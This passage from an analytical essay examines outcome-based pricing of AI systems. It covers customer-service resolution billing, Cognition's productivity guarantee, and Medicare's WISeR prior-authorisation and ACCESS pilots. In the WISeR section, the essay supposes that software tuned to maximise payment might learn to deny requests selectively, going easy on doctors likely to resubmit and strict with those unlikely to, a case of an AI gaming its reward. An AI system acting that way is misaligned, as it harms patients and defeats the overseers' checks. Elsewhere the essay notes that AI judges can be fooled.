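Intercom charges for a *confirmed resolution* when the customer replies with something like "that helped", and for an *assumed resolution* when the customer receives an answer and leaves without asking for more. When a buyer runs Fin on another company's help-desk software, Intercom waits 24 hours before assuming a resolution. Intercom acknowledges that it charges for a frustrated customer who gives up, unless Fin detects the frustration and hands the conversation to a person. If the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help, Intercom cancels the charge.

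Some of the detailed rules favour Intercom. It charges $1.99 for a resolved phone call, and counts a call as resolved if the line drops for any reason after the caller has received one answer. If a customer in a chat asks for a person but gives up when Fin first asks for some details, Intercom still charges, although it says elsewhere on the same page that it never charges when a customer asks for a person.

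Zendesk waits 72 hours for any follow-up, then uses a large language model to assess from the conversation whether the agent dealt with the request satisfactorily. If the assessment is positive, Zendesk calls the resolution "verified" and deducts it from the buyer's allowance. Otherwise, it calls the resolution "contained" and doesn't charge for it. Under Atlassian's *About customer service agent resolutions*, a resolution also needs a positive assessment from a language model, along with a complete answer and no handover to a person. Atlassian presents its count of resolutions partly as a way to plan for future changes to billing, so it may not yet charge buyers by that count.

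| What happens | Fin | Zendesk | Atlassian |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer says the answer helped | Counts | Counts if the AI judge agrees | Counts if the AI judge agrees |
| The customer gives up in silence | Counts, unless Fin notices and hands over | Counts if the AI judge is fooled | Counts if the AI judge is fooled |
| The customer believes a wrong answer | Counts | Counts if the AI judge misses the error | Counts if the AI judge misses the error |
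| The agent hands over to a person, as the buyer instructed | Counts | Does not count | Does not count |

An AI judge can detect an irrelevant answer or an annoyed customer that a rule counting silence as success would miss. It is less likely to detect a clear, polite answer that misstates the buyer's policy, because it would need access to the policy as well as the conversation.

The last row of the table reflects a change at Intercom, which now charges for "outcomes", including handovers that the buyer has set up in advance (*Understanding Fin outcomes*). These handovers can be useful, for example when Fin collects the details of a claim before a person decides it, but the buyer then pays for both Fin and the person.

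Definitions also affect how good an agent looks. Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) describes a new formula for the automated resolution rate that counts contained resolutions as well as verified ones. If 5,000 of 10,000 conversations are verified resolutions and another 1,000 are contained, the rate rises from 50% under the old formula to 60% under the new one, although the agent, its answers and the bill have not changed.

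### Who counts, and how a buyer can object

All three vendors count resolutions with their own software. Velasco (2026), in *Pricing por resultado en IA*, compares this to having the referee on the payroll, because the company that certifies the result earns money by doing so.

Buyers can at least see which results they were charged for. Intercom lets them open every conversation it has charged for, and Zendesk began showing the type of resolution on each ticket after buyers complained that they couldn't tell which results led to charges. Neither company's published billing rules set out a procedure for disputing a charge, though a large buyer may have negotiated one. Buyers without one can complain to customer support, cap their spending or switch the agent off.

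*Fin's flawed resolution assumption* (bosbeest, 2025), a buyer's complaint on Intercom's public forum, describes 40 conversations, 16 of which Intercom had marked as resolved. By the buyer's count, Fin had not solved the problem in 9 of those 16, which makes the resolution rate 7 out of 40, or 17.5% (the post gives 12.5%), compared with Intercom's 40%. The buyer could not change the labels. Six days before the post, Intercom had told buyers at an event that it would not charge if a member of the buyer's staff replied after Fin. It now said this was a mistake, and that it would charge unless the customer had asked for more help.

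A buyer has little reason to contest such charges one by one. The nine conversations cost $8.91, or $0.99 each, and two minutes of checking by an employee paid $30 an hour costs $1.

Checking a random sample makes more sense, because the buyer also learns how often the agent is wrong. Reading 200 conversations at two minutes each would cost about $200. If six contained wrong answers, the buyer could be fairly confident that the true error rate was between 1% and 6%. The buyer may not recover $200 in charges, but the sample could reveal a much larger loss.

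### The wrong answer that a customer accepts

Suppose a shop's customers start 10,000 conversations in a month, and the vendor bills 6,000 of them as resolved at 99 cents each, or $5,940. In 3% of those 6,000, the customer accepts a wrong answer. The vendor earns $178 on these 180 errors. If each error costs the shop $50, perhaps for a replacement it did not owe, the shop loses $9,000. If each costs $800, the shop loses $144,000, about 24 times the vendor's bill.

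A refund of $178 would hardly matter to the shop, and the contract gives the vendor no reason to look for the errors. Suppose an extra check costing 5 cents per conversation would catch half of them. It would cost the vendor $500 and save the shop $4,500 even at the lower figure. If the check helps the agent give the right answer, the vendor still earns the same 99 cents per conversation. If it sends those 90 conversations to a person instead, the vendor loses another $89 in fees. Even a much higher fee at risk would not make the check pay, because *q* in the earlier formula is zero for an error that nobody detects. The vendor might still run the check for fear of losing the shop's business.

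The shop may still be better off with the agent. According to Rike and Buchanan, McCabe put the full cost of a resolution by a person at $26. At that price, employees would cost $156,000 to resolve the same 6,000 conversations, so the shop would save about $6,000 by using the agent, even with errors at $800 each. But $26 is a vendor's estimate. If employees cost the shop $6 per resolution, using the agent would leave it about $114,000 worse off, before subtracting the cost of the mistakes employees would make.

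The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes a real error of this kind, though nothing in the decision suggests that Air Canada paid for its chatbot by results. In November 2022, on the day his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced bereavement fares. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. According to another page of the website, which the chatbot linked to, the airline did not accept applications after travel.

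Moffatt booked a flight that day and applied for the refund six days later, after a waiting period of 24 or 72 hours would have expired. Intercom cancels a charge when the customer returns to the same conversation, but Moffatt used a refund form and then email. An AI judge reading only the chat would probably have approved the answer, because it was clear and addressed the question.

In February 2023, an Air Canada employee admitted that the airline's chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline and the customer could not agree on a refund. A year later, a British Columbia small claims tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages. It rejected the airline's argument that it was not liable for what its chatbot told customers. The customer bore the loss until that ruling, and would have continued to bear it without bringing a claim.

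### Custom deals at OpenAI and Salesforce

In August 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works* reported that OpenAI had begun charging some major customers only when its AI completed tasks such as handling support queries. The report relied on unnamed sources, and OpenAI does not appear to have published any terms, so it is unclear who decides whether the AI has completed a task.

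Salesforce, which sells software for managing sales and customer service, told investors on an August earnings call that customers could pay per user, by usage or by outcome, and that an outcome could be a completed transaction or a business result (Salesforce, 2026). It also expected to complete its purchase of Fin, formerly Intercom, within weeks. Rike and Buchanan put the price at about $3.6 billion.

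According to 董's *Salesforce为例，AI改变软件“定价模式*, a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting, Salesforce's custom contracts can base its fees on the extra revenue its AI brings in or the support costs it saves. Marc Benioff, the chief executive, wants to be able to charge $2 because the software has earned the customer $20 or $40. Such fees track the buyer's benefit much more closely than a count of closed conversations, but they require a baseline against which to measure the added revenue or savings.

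Miguel Milano, Salesforce's chief operating officer, described a large digital platform that uses a Salesforce agent to contact merchants who have signed up but are not selling anything. The agent has about 1,500 such interactions a day. Salesforce was negotiating either an outcome-based or an unlimited deal with this customer, which Milano valued at $40 million.

Some of those merchants would have started selling anyway, just as some British patients would have had fewer relapses without the drugs. A contract that paid for every revived merchant would credit the agent with all of them. The platform could avoid this by keeping the agent from contacting a random group of merchants and paying only for the difference between the groups. 董 also cites guidance from Stripe, a payments company, which warns that customers may dispute a vendor's claim to an improvement that could have come from marketing,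 product changes or the time of year.

### Cognition's $10 million guarantee

Cognition sells Devin, an AI agent that writes software. In June, its chief executive, Scott Wu (2026), promised in *AI should earn its keep* that if Devin delivered less engineering value than a customer was paying for, Cognition would cover the difference with credits of up to $10 million. Cognition's *The AI Productivity Guarantee* limits the offer to enterprise customers that use Devin on a large scale and meet technical and other requirements.

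Cognition itself measures the value of Devin's work. Another of its AI agents reviews each task Devin finishes, decides whether the result was useful, and estimates how many hours a human engineer would have needed to produce it. Near the end of the annual contract, Cognition converts the hours into dollars at a standard rate and compares the total with the customer's usage. For example, if a customer has used $2 million worth of Devin and the agent estimates that the useful work would have taken an engineer 15,000 hours, then at $100 an hour the work is worth $1.5 million, and Cognition owes the customer the $500,000 difference in credits.

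Those credits cost Cognition less than $500,000, because it pays only for the extra computing. They may also be worth less than $500,000 to the buyer, since a company disappointed with Devin may not want more of it. A customer that gets exactly $2 million of work for its $2 million receives nothing under the guarantee, although it has gained nothing from the purchase.

Cognition's *Estimating the Productivity of an Autonomous AI Software Engineer* (2026) describes a test of the measuring agent on 233 tasks for which users had estimated how long the work would have taken them. About half of the agent's estimates were within a factor of two of the users'. Over thousands of tasks, random errors largely cancel out, as they did with the disability scores in Britain. Cognition also leaves its totals low, which favours the buyer; in the test, the users' estimates added up to 1.4 times the agent's.

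But averaging does not remove errors that are all in the same direction. Cognition acknowledges that some users knew they were talking to the company, and that the volunteers may have been its more enthusiastic customers. If these users overstated the time Devin saved them, the agent has learned to overstate it too.

The test for usefulness is also weak. When a task produces proposed code changes, Cognition counts it as useful if the buyer accepts at least one. If the accepted code earns credit for 10 hours of work but contains a bug that takes the buyer's engineers 40 hours to find and fix, the buyer is 30 hours worse off, but Cognition would still count a gain of 10 hours under the guarantee. Cognition acknowledges that its method misses defects found after acceptance, and that an hour of engineering may go into a project the buyer later cancels.

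### How much of the extra code is useful

The method's reliance on accepted code matters more because more accepted code does not reliably mean more benefit. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had set a target of doubling accepted pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues review before accepting it. The company nearly reached this target in the tenth month.

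Developers can game such a target by splitting one change into several. But in the study by He and colleagues, the extra pull requests were larger than earlier ones, and a greater share of them were new features and bug fixes. The share that developers later reversed did not rise, and neither did the rate of later fixes. This is fairly good evidence that the company got more real work done, but the developers chose when to start using AI, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

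However, each reviewer had to handle about twice as many pull requests, and people increasingly approved them without comment. Software soon reviewed more changes than people did. Under a contract priced per accepted pull request, the customer would have paid for the extra output, with no deduction for the extra review work. Less careful reviewing could also let more defects go unnoticed for a while, so the steady reversal rate is somewhat less reassuring.

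Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) looked at later stages of software development in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Tools that complete code as the developer types raised coding activity by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. But developers started only 50% more projects and released only 30% more software, as Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity*. In four large app stores, the number of new apps rose but downloads did not rise to match.

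Comparing 30% with 180% slightly exaggerates the problem. The researchers did not estimate how agents that work alone affect releases, because those agents cannot release software themselves, so 140% is a fairer comparison. Even then, a buyer that paid for coding activity would pay about 1.8 times as much per release as before.

Demirer and colleagues explain the gap by human work that AI has not sped up, such as reviewing and testing. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In a simple model with that elasticity, where *A* is coding, *H* is the human work that follows it, and the two matter equally, output is

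(½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

If both start at 1 and coding rises 140% to 2.4, output rises by only 23%. Even unlimited coding would raise output by no more than 26%. A vendor paid for code would profit from every increase in coding, while the buyer would gain almost nothing from the later increases.

### What vendors cannot control

Vendors can fairly reply that they already lose money under pay-per-result contracts when their systems visibly fail. Salesforce reports that its help agent has handled more than 5 million conversations and resolved 64% of them without human help. A vendor paid per resolution would have covered the computing costs of the other roughly 1.8 million conversations and earned nothing from them.

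Fin's performance also depends on the buyer. Fin answers from the buyer's help pages, so it will repeat an out-of-date refund policy if the buyer has left one there. The buyer sets many of the rules for when Fin should hand over to a person. This is the double moral hazard described earlier, and a vendor that had to pay for every wrong answer would be insuring the buyer against its own carelessness. Blaming the buyer's pages would have been a weaker defence in the Air Canada case, because the airline's website stated the correct policy.

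Buyers can manipulate the count too. If Intercom had kept its promise not to charge when an employee replied, a shop could have had its staff add a friendly line to every conversation and paid nothing. bosbeest suspected that Intercom dropped the promise because it feared this. Under Cognition's guarantee, a buyer could delay accepting code until Cognition had calculated the credits.

Pegasystems charges a fixed fee for each case its software completes. It told CIO Dive that a price based on completed work "cannot be disputed". Both sides can see when an insurance claim is closed, but they may still disagree about whether the decision was right. Paul Fisher, chief information officer of Seton Hall University, thought that paying his help desk only for satisfactory outcomes might save money, but said the contract would have to define those outcomes very precisely.

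Rike and Buchanan report that Decagon, which also sells customer-service agents, says the vast majority of its customers choose to pay for each conversation, whether or not the agent resolves it. Those buyers have no resolutions to dispute, but they also pay for the failures. In April 2026, HubSpot switched from charging $1 per conversation to charging 50 cents per resolved conversation. A buyer whose agent resolves 60% of conversations now pays an average of 30 cents per conversation instead of $1, so the new terms would have been attractive even to a buyer that didn't care about the vendor's incentives.

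## Medicare's WISeR programme: AI contractors paid from the spending they prevent

A vendor that charges per resolved conversation earns the same fee for a wrong answer as for a right one if the customer accepts it. Medicare, the American public health insurance mainly for people aged 65 and over, is testing a more lopsided arrangement, in which AI vendors earn a share of a treatment's cost when they refuse it and nothing when they approve it.

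Doctors in traditional Medicare can usually treat patients first and bill afterwards. Private insurers more often require prior authorisation, meaning the doctor has to ask for approval before the treatment. In January 2026 CMS, which runs Medicare, began testing prior authorisation for more than a dozen treatments in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The pilot, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model, or WISeR, is due to run until the end of 2031. The treatments include steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and, in some states, skin substitutes for wounds that heal slowly.

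CMS chose six companies and assigned each one a single state (WEDI, 2025). Each company's software helps check prior authorization requests against Medicare's existing coverage rules, and a clinician must review any request the company intends to refuse. Bair (2026), in *AI-Assisted Prior Authorization in Traditional Medicare*, therefore calls the process AI-assisted. A doctor can also treat the patient without submitting a request, in which case Medicare holds the claim while the company reviews the patient's records and decides whether Medicare should pay.

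### How Medicare calculates the payment

The official rates appear in CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026). When a vendor refuses a request in advance, it can earn

regional benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier.

The regional benchmark is the average amount Medicare paid for the treatment in that area over the previous 12 months. It includes most other services billed for the same day and excludes the patient's share of the bill. If the vendor instead refuses a claim after the treatment, the calculation starts from what Medicare would have paid on that claim.

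The discount accounts for claims that Medicare's regional contractors were already refusing before the pilot began. It equals the share of claims for that treatment that they refused as medically unnecessary in 2025. The quality multiplier is 100% for vendors that score at least 85% on CMS's quality measures, 95% for those that score 60% to 84%, and 90% for those that score lower.

With a benchmark of $10,000, a 3% discount and a full quality score, the vendor earns $2,425 for a refusal, or about 24% of the benchmark. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, earlier put the vendor's share at up to 20%. CMS amended the payment method in December 2025, so the 20% figure may come from an earlier version.

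The vendor is paid a share of the savings, and the discount is a crude adjustment for refusals that would have happened anyway. It doesn't account for the cost of the care patients receive after a refusal. Suppose a patient is refused a $10,000 treatment and has an $8,000 operation instead. Medicare saves $2,000 but owes the vendor $2,425, so it is $425 worse off. CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) mentions extra surgery and new painkiller prescriptions as effects that CMS may monitor, but the payment formula doesn't subtract their cost.

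A refusal to pay after treatment comes too late to spare the patient an unnecessary procedure. It saves Medicare money by leaving the doctor, or sometimes the patient, with the bill, although it may discourage the doctor from performing similar procedures in future.

### What a wrongful denial is worth

To be cautious, suppose that the vendor keeps only 15% of the $10,000, or $1,500, and ignore the other adjustments.

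| Vendor's decision | Vendor's pay | Who bears a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Approves a justified treatment | $0 | No mistake |
| Approves an unjustified treatment | $0 | Medicare, and a patient who has a needless procedure |
| Refuses an unjustified treatment | $1,500 | No mistake |
| Refuses a justified treatment | $1,500, unless someone overturns the refusal | The patient, and the doctor if treatment goes ahead |

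The vendor has a good reason to look for waste, since it gives up $1,500 when it approves an unjustified treatment. But it is paid for any refusal that stands, so it earns the same for wrongly refusing a justified treatment if nobody challenges the decision.

Let *S* be the payment for a refusal that stands, and *u* the chance that a resubmission or appeal overturns it. Let *k* be the extra cost of refusing instead of approving, *m* the chance that an audit catches the error, and *P* the resulting penalty. The vendor's expected gain from a wrongful denial is

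(1 − u) × S − k − m × P.

If doctors overturn 30% of wrongful denials, each one costs the vendor an extra $100, and audits catch 2% of wrongful denials at a penalty of $5,000 each, the vendor gains an average of $850 per wrongful denial. That is $1,050 in expected payment, minus $100 in extra costs and $100 in expected penalties. Doctors would have to overturn 87% of wrongful denials to eliminate the gain, or 92% at the official payment of $2,425.

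For a cheap treatment with a benchmark of $500, however, a 15% share is only $75, and on the same assumptions the vendor loses about $148 on each wrongful denial. The incentive to deny wrongly is therefore strongest for expensive treatments such as implanted nerve stimulators. Apart from the official rates, these percentages and costs are invented, but they show what each of Medicare's safeguards has to achieve.

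### Whether the safeguards remove the gain

CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* presents clinician review as the first protection against wrongful denials. The review makes a denial more expensive than an approval, which software can issue alone. But if a clinician costs $200 an hour and spends 15 minutes on a case, *k* rises by $50, which is small compared with $1,500. The review helps more if clinicians often overrule the software. But they work for the vendor, and EFF points to research showing that AI recommendations often influence people's decisions.

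Clinicians also have to apply the rules on paperwork. The guide lets a vendor refuse a request for technical errors or insufficient documentation, and its payment conditions do not exclude such refusals. But CMS's shorter account of the payment method says the treatment must fail the coverage criteria for the vendor to be paid. It matters which reading CMS applies, because a patient may need a treatment that the doctor has documented badly.

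Resubmission is probably the most useful safeguard for a patient who is still waiting. The doctor can send more evidence as often as necessary and ask to discuss the case with one of the vendor's clinicians. The vendor pays for every review and loses its fee if it approves a resubmission made within 120 days. This raises both *k* and *u*, but only when a doctor persists. A small practice with nobody to handle the paperwork may give up after one refusal.

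CMS also says that it pays only once per patient and treatment, so a vendor has no reason to refuse the same request repeatedly to collect more fees. The vendor can still earn a fee by refusing it once. Under the guide's definitions, a request also counts as new if it comes from a different doctor, or from the same doctor more than 120 days after the first decision, so the vendor can apparently earn another payment in either case.

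If a doctor wins an appeal, CMS withholds the vendor's payment or takes it back. This corrects the outcome metric, because spending on a treatment that Medicare should have covered no longer counts as a saving. But the vendor loses only money it should never have received. Without another cost or penalty, wrongful denials would remain profitable on average unless every one was certain to be overturned. If doctors win appeals against 30% of wrongful denials, the vendor would need to pay an additional $3,500 for each overturned denial to remove the expected gain.

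Appeals have a bigger gap. Under the guide, a doctor who wants to appeal after a refusal must first provide the treatment, submit a claim and wait for Medicare to deny it. If the patient decides not to risk the bill and goes without the treatment, there is no claim to appeal, even though that patient may have suffered the most from the refusal.

Audits could find such cases because auditors can examine refusals that nobody has challenged. CMS says it will audit vendors regularly and include accuracy in their quality scores. Yet the multiplier puts at most 10% of a vendor's pay at risk. A vendor with 1,000 correct refusals at $1,500 each earns $1.5 million. If it adds 112 wrongful refusals that are never overturned, and its quality score falls from the top band to the bottom, it still earns slightly more than before. Further errors don't reduce the multiplier once the vendor is in the bottom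 band.

CMS has stronger powers, including withholding payment and removing a vendor from the pilot. If a vendor expects to earn $20 million by 2031, a one-percentage-point rise in the chance of removal reduces its expected earnings by $200,000, more than the $150,000 it would lose through the multiplier. The threat of removal may be the best deterrent in the scheme, but vendors have to believe that CMS will carry it out, and CMS would then have to find someone else to review that state's requests.

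A vendor could still game the system without refusing everyone, by being lenient with doctors who usually resubmit and strict with those who don't. Software tuned to maximise payment might learn to do this without anyone intending it. A vendor could also exploit the rule that exempts doctors from prior authorisation once they have made at least 10 requests and had 90% of them approved. If it would otherwise approve 91 of a doctor's 100 requests, refusing two more would keep that doctor in the programme and preserve any future fees. EFF's account of the released records does not describe either kind of gaming.

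### When a delay harms the patient

If a patient spends six weeks in pain waiting for a decision, the payment rules don't make the vendor pay for that harm. The vendor doesn't profit directly from the wait either, because it earns no fee on a request without a decision. But it saves on wages if it hires too few reviewers, and its main automatic penalty is a lower quality score. For a vendor that would otherwise earn $1 million in a quarter, the largest possible deduction is $100,000, or $100 per patient if 1,000 patients receive late decisions.

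CMS can impose other penalties for poor service, and a patient's claim against a vendor would be a separate legal question. CMS planned to monitor unplanned hospital stays, emergency visits and deaths, but for now the quality adjustment reflects accuracy and timeliness, not whether patients recover. CMS's ACCESS programme, by contrast, pays for measured improvement in patients' health.

### What the first year's records document

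EFF sued CMS for records of the pilot, and *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) announced the release of about 1,000 pages. Two of the vendors together denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, according to EFF, and Virtix Health, the vendor for Washington, denied more requests than it approved.

These figures don't show how many denials were wrong or how many were later overturned by doctors. CMS picked treatments it considers prone to overuse, so a careful reviewer might also refuse many requests. Before the launch, Innovaccer told CMS that it would automatically approve all requests in Ohio until its software was ready. That policy would have earned Innovaccer nothing and let wasteful treatments through.

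The evidence of delay is firmer, because much of it comes from CMS. CMS expected decisions within three days, but one status report mentions a request left unanswered for 83 days. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* describes letters that CMS sent to four of the six vendors between January and March. In New Jersey, 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter from Genzeon, some for as long as 23 days. In Arizona, Zyter had sent no decision letters when CMS wrote to it on 27 February.

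CMS questioned Virtix's "denial patterns" and its blank or incomplete letters. It also threatened to withhold payment from Innovaccer after the company missed an extended deadline for its online portal. Genzeon accepted "full responsibility" and said it had fixed most causes of the backlog. Zyter blamed a late start and technical faults, which it said had not affected clinical reviews.

Doctors described worse consequences on feedback forms about Innovaccer. They wrote of patients crying in pain while waiting for procedures, and of surgery cancelled because approvals had not arrived. In April, 16 hospitals in Washington told their trade association that approval alone now took four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two weeks. These accounts may be skewed, because hospitals lose income when Medicare refuses a treatment and people with bad experiences are more likely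 to complain. But the accounts fit the delays that CMS recorded. As Hanson notes, CMS's letters do not establish that patients lost care they needed.

### Fewer procedures, but which ones?

*Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) summarises the best evidence on the pilot's overall effect, a study by Neprash and Barnett in *JAMA*. They compared the six pilot states with the rest of the country during the pilot's first six months. Steroid injections into the spine fell by 7% in the pilot states and rose by 14% elsewhere. Other targeted treatments fell by 22% in the pilot states and by 4% elsewhere.

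They also looked at treatments that CMS had planned to include but never did. Their use fell by 2% in the pilot states and rose by 5% elsewhere, a difference that was not statistically significant. This is fairly strong evidence that the pilot, rather than some wider change in those states, caused most of the drop in targeted treatments.

The drop in procedures is much weaker evidence that the pilot reduced waste. Neprash and Barnett could not tell whether the procedures that weren't performed were unnecessary, and a backlog of unanswered requests can reduce procedures just as accurate reviews can. The effect also faded between the first quarter and the second, which may be because doctors learned what evidence to send or because patients had postponed treatments later.

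The drop in procedures doesn't measure Medicare's net savings either, because the study counted procedures, not money, and its data included patients with other insurance. Medicare may save money when doctors stop requesting treatments they expect a vendor to refuse, and it owes the vendor nothing for those. But vendors' fees and the cost of alternative treatments have to be subtracted from any savings. Official payment figures will arrive slowly, since CMS waits at least 120 days after each quarter before settling what it owes. By early December 2026, it could have begun settling only the first two quarters.

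An independent review of randomly chosen denials, including those nobody appealed, would help most. The fall in procedures would look much more like a success if reviewers found that 5% of the denials were wrong than if 40% were.

### Medicare's defence and the response in Congress

CMS argues that unnecessary procedures hurt taxpayers and also harm patients through pain, bleeding and infection. One estimate in its 2025 request is that Medicare spent between $1.9 billion and $5.8 billion on low-value care in 2022. CMS stresses in its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* that the pilot leaves Medicare's coverage rules unchanged and excludes emergency care and other treatments that would be dangerous to delay. Doctors can ask for a decision within two days if waiting would endanger a patient.

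After CMS introduced prior authorisation for five kinds of outpatient procedure in an earlier programme, half-yearly spending on them fell from $51 million in 2019 to $35 million in 2023. An evaluation of CMS's earlier prior authorisation programme for routine ambulance journeys found no rise in emergency visits, hospital stays or deaths.

This is a reasonable case for prior authorisation, but it leaves open whether reviewers should earn more by refusing more. Hanson reports that Medicare's regional contractors normally receive the cost of their reviews, whatever they decide. CMS could keep the AI tools and the coverage rules but pay vendors a fixed fee per review, with larger penalties for both wrongful approvals and wrongful denials. A fixed fee would give vendors less reason to search hard for waste, but it would remove the reward for wrongful denials.

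WISeR may not continue to exclude urgent care. A CMS planning document from June 2025, which EFF obtained, lists cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances among possible additions. Delays to some of these services could be fatal, not just painful as in the current pilot.

In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, concluded that CMS should have submitted the notice launching WISeR to Congress before it took effect. A Republican-led House committee voted in June to bar federal money for the pilot, but the spending bill containing the ban stalled. In July the Senate refused, by a party-line vote of 50 to 46, to take up a repeal (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*). The temporary spending law that has kept WISeR running expires on 11 December. Democrats, who led the repeal attempt, take control of both chambers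 on 3 January.

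## Medicare's ACCESS programme: payment for measured improvement in patients

Another Medicare pilot, ACCESS (Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions), pays companies when patients' health improves, whereas WISeR pays AI vendors from the spending they prevent. ACCESS began on 5 July 2026 and will run for ten years. Care organisations receive a fixed sum for each patient whose long-term condition they manage for a year, but they earn all of it only if enough patients reach health targets. They can choose their own methods, including nurses, apps, connected devices and AI. CMS's *Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions (ACCESS) Model Request for Applications* gives the example of an online programme that treats joint and muscle pain with AI-guided exercise, overseen by a physical therapist.

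In April, PALTmed (2026), an association for long-term care clinicians, reported that CMS had accepted more than 150 organisations, most of which had never served Medicare patients. Counts of participants since the launch differ. *CMS ACCESS Model launches in July* (O'Reilly) lists nearly 200, including Headspace, Noom, Weight Watchers and Withings, while *New Medicare ACCESS model aims to reward results, not volume* (Payerchin, 2026) gives 160 as of September. Neither figure shows how many patients have enrolled.

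### Rates and targets

The current terms are in CMS's *Model Payment Amounts and Performance Targets*, which applies until the end of 2027 and changes parts of the original request. The amounts below are yearly maximums per patient.

| Track | First year | Later years | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early heart, kidney and metabolic disease, such as high blood pressure | $360 | $180 | Blood pressure and weight, plus cholesterol and blood sugar where relevant |
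| Established disease, such as diabetes or moderate kidney disease | $420 | $210 | The same measures, with different limits for some patients |
| Long-term muscle and joint pain | $180 | None | Better scores for pain and function |
| Depression and anxiety | $180 | $90 | Lower symptom scores, or scores that stay low |

For most measures, a patient can meet the target either by improving enough or by finishing below a set level. The example in the request was a fall of 10 millimetres of mercury (mmHg) in systolic blood pressure, the higher of the two numbers in a reading. The current terms require a fall of 15 mmHg or a final reading below 130.

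A patient counts as a success only after meeting every target that applies. If a patient has four targets and an 80% chance of meeting each, independently of the others, the chance of meeting all four is 41%.

Targets also restart each year. A patient whose systolic pressure falls from 160 to 145 meets the target in the first year but misses it in the second if the pressure stays at 145, because the new target is another 15-point fall or a reading below 130.

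### From patients' results to payment

CMS divides the number of patients who met all their targets by the number who should have finished the year. It compares this attainment rate with a threshold of 50%:

share of full payment = attainment rate ÷ 50%, with a minimum of 50% and a maximum of 100%.

At 40% attainment, the organisation keeps 80% of the full payment. At 20%, the division gives 40%, but the organisation still keeps 50%.

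The reduction applies only to Medicare's 80% share of the fee. For a patient with established disease, Medicare pays up to $336 of the $420 fee, and the patient owes the other $84 unless the organisation waives it. For 1,000 such patients, Medicare's payments are as follows.

| Attainment rate | Share of full payment | Medicare pays |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | $168,000 |
| 20% | 50% | $168,000 |
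| 25% | 50% | $168,000 |
| 40% | 80% | $268,800 |
| 50% | 100% | $336,000 |
| 80% | 100% | $336,000 |

CMS pays half of its share in monthly instalments and withholds the rest until after the year ends, so the most the organisation can lose for poor results is the withheld half, $168,000. In that case, if it collects the $84 from each patient, its total income falls from $420,000 to $252,000, a loss of 40%.

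Between 25% and 50% attainment, each extra success earns the organisation $672, twice Medicare's yearly payment for one patient. Suppose a follow-up call costs $10 per patient and raises the attainment rate by two percentage points. For 1,000 patients, the calls would cost $10,000 and earn $13,440. They would earn nothing if attainment were already above 50%, or too low for the calls to lift it past 25%.

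In practice, an organisation can't be sure during the year where it will finish, so one expecting 52% still has reason to help more patients. CMS had also planned to raise the threshold with each year of participation, but the current terms keep it at 50% for everyone through 2027.

The payment floor is a bigger weakness. The low cost of serving each additional patient, which CMS gives in its request as the reason AI services suit payment by results, also lets an organisation profit without helping anyone. If an automated service costs $100 per patient, an organisation that helps nobody still makes a profit of at least $68 per patient. CMS can expel organisations with poor results, and that threat may matter more than the payment formula.

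CMS can make a second reduction, of up to 25%, when more than 10% of patients start certain duplicate services elsewhere. If both reductions apply, CMS makes only the larger one.

### Improvement by chance

A patient's blood pressure varies from day to day even when their health is stable. Suppose a patient's readings vary around a steady average with a standard deviation of 8 mmHg (some patients' readings will vary more). The difference between two independent readings then has a standard deviation of 8 × √2, or 11.3 mmHg, so there is a 19% chance that the second reading is at least 10 mmHg lower with no real improvement.

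CMS's current rules reduce this problem. They raise the required fall to 15 points, which cuts the chance of reaching it through random variation alone to 9%. They also require each result an organisation submits to average at least three readings, which would cut the chance to 1% if the readings were independent. Readings taken minutes apart are not, because the same stress or missed pill can affect all of them, so the true figure probably lies between 1% and 9%. With a standard deviation of 12 mmHg, the chance of a 15-point fall between two single readings rises back to 19%.

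A connected blood-pressure cuff can produce hundreds of readings a year, and CMS's published terms do not appear to specify which eligible readings an organisation must submit. An organisation might, for example, have four independent averages to choose from at the start and four at the end.

| Readings compared | Chance of a 10-point fall | Chance of a 15-point fall |
|---|---|---|
| Two single readings | 19% | 9% |
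| Two averages of three readings | 6% | 1% |
| Highest of four averages at the start, lowest of four at the end | 44% | 12% |

The alternative target, a final reading below 130, is easier to meet by luck. If a patient's average stays at 132, the average of three readings has a 33% chance of falling below 130. If the organisation can choose the lowest of three such averages, the chance rises to 70%.

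Patients are also more likely to enrol after an unusually high reading or during a bad spell of depression, so regression to the mean will produce some improvement, as it did in Britain's multiple sclerosis scheme.

Chance can also cost an organisation money. If its patients have a true success rate of 50% and CMS assesses 100 of them, it loses about 4% of Medicare's payment on average, because bad luck reduces its pay but good luck doesn't increase it. With 1,000 patients, the average loss is about 1%.

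### Which patients and which dates count

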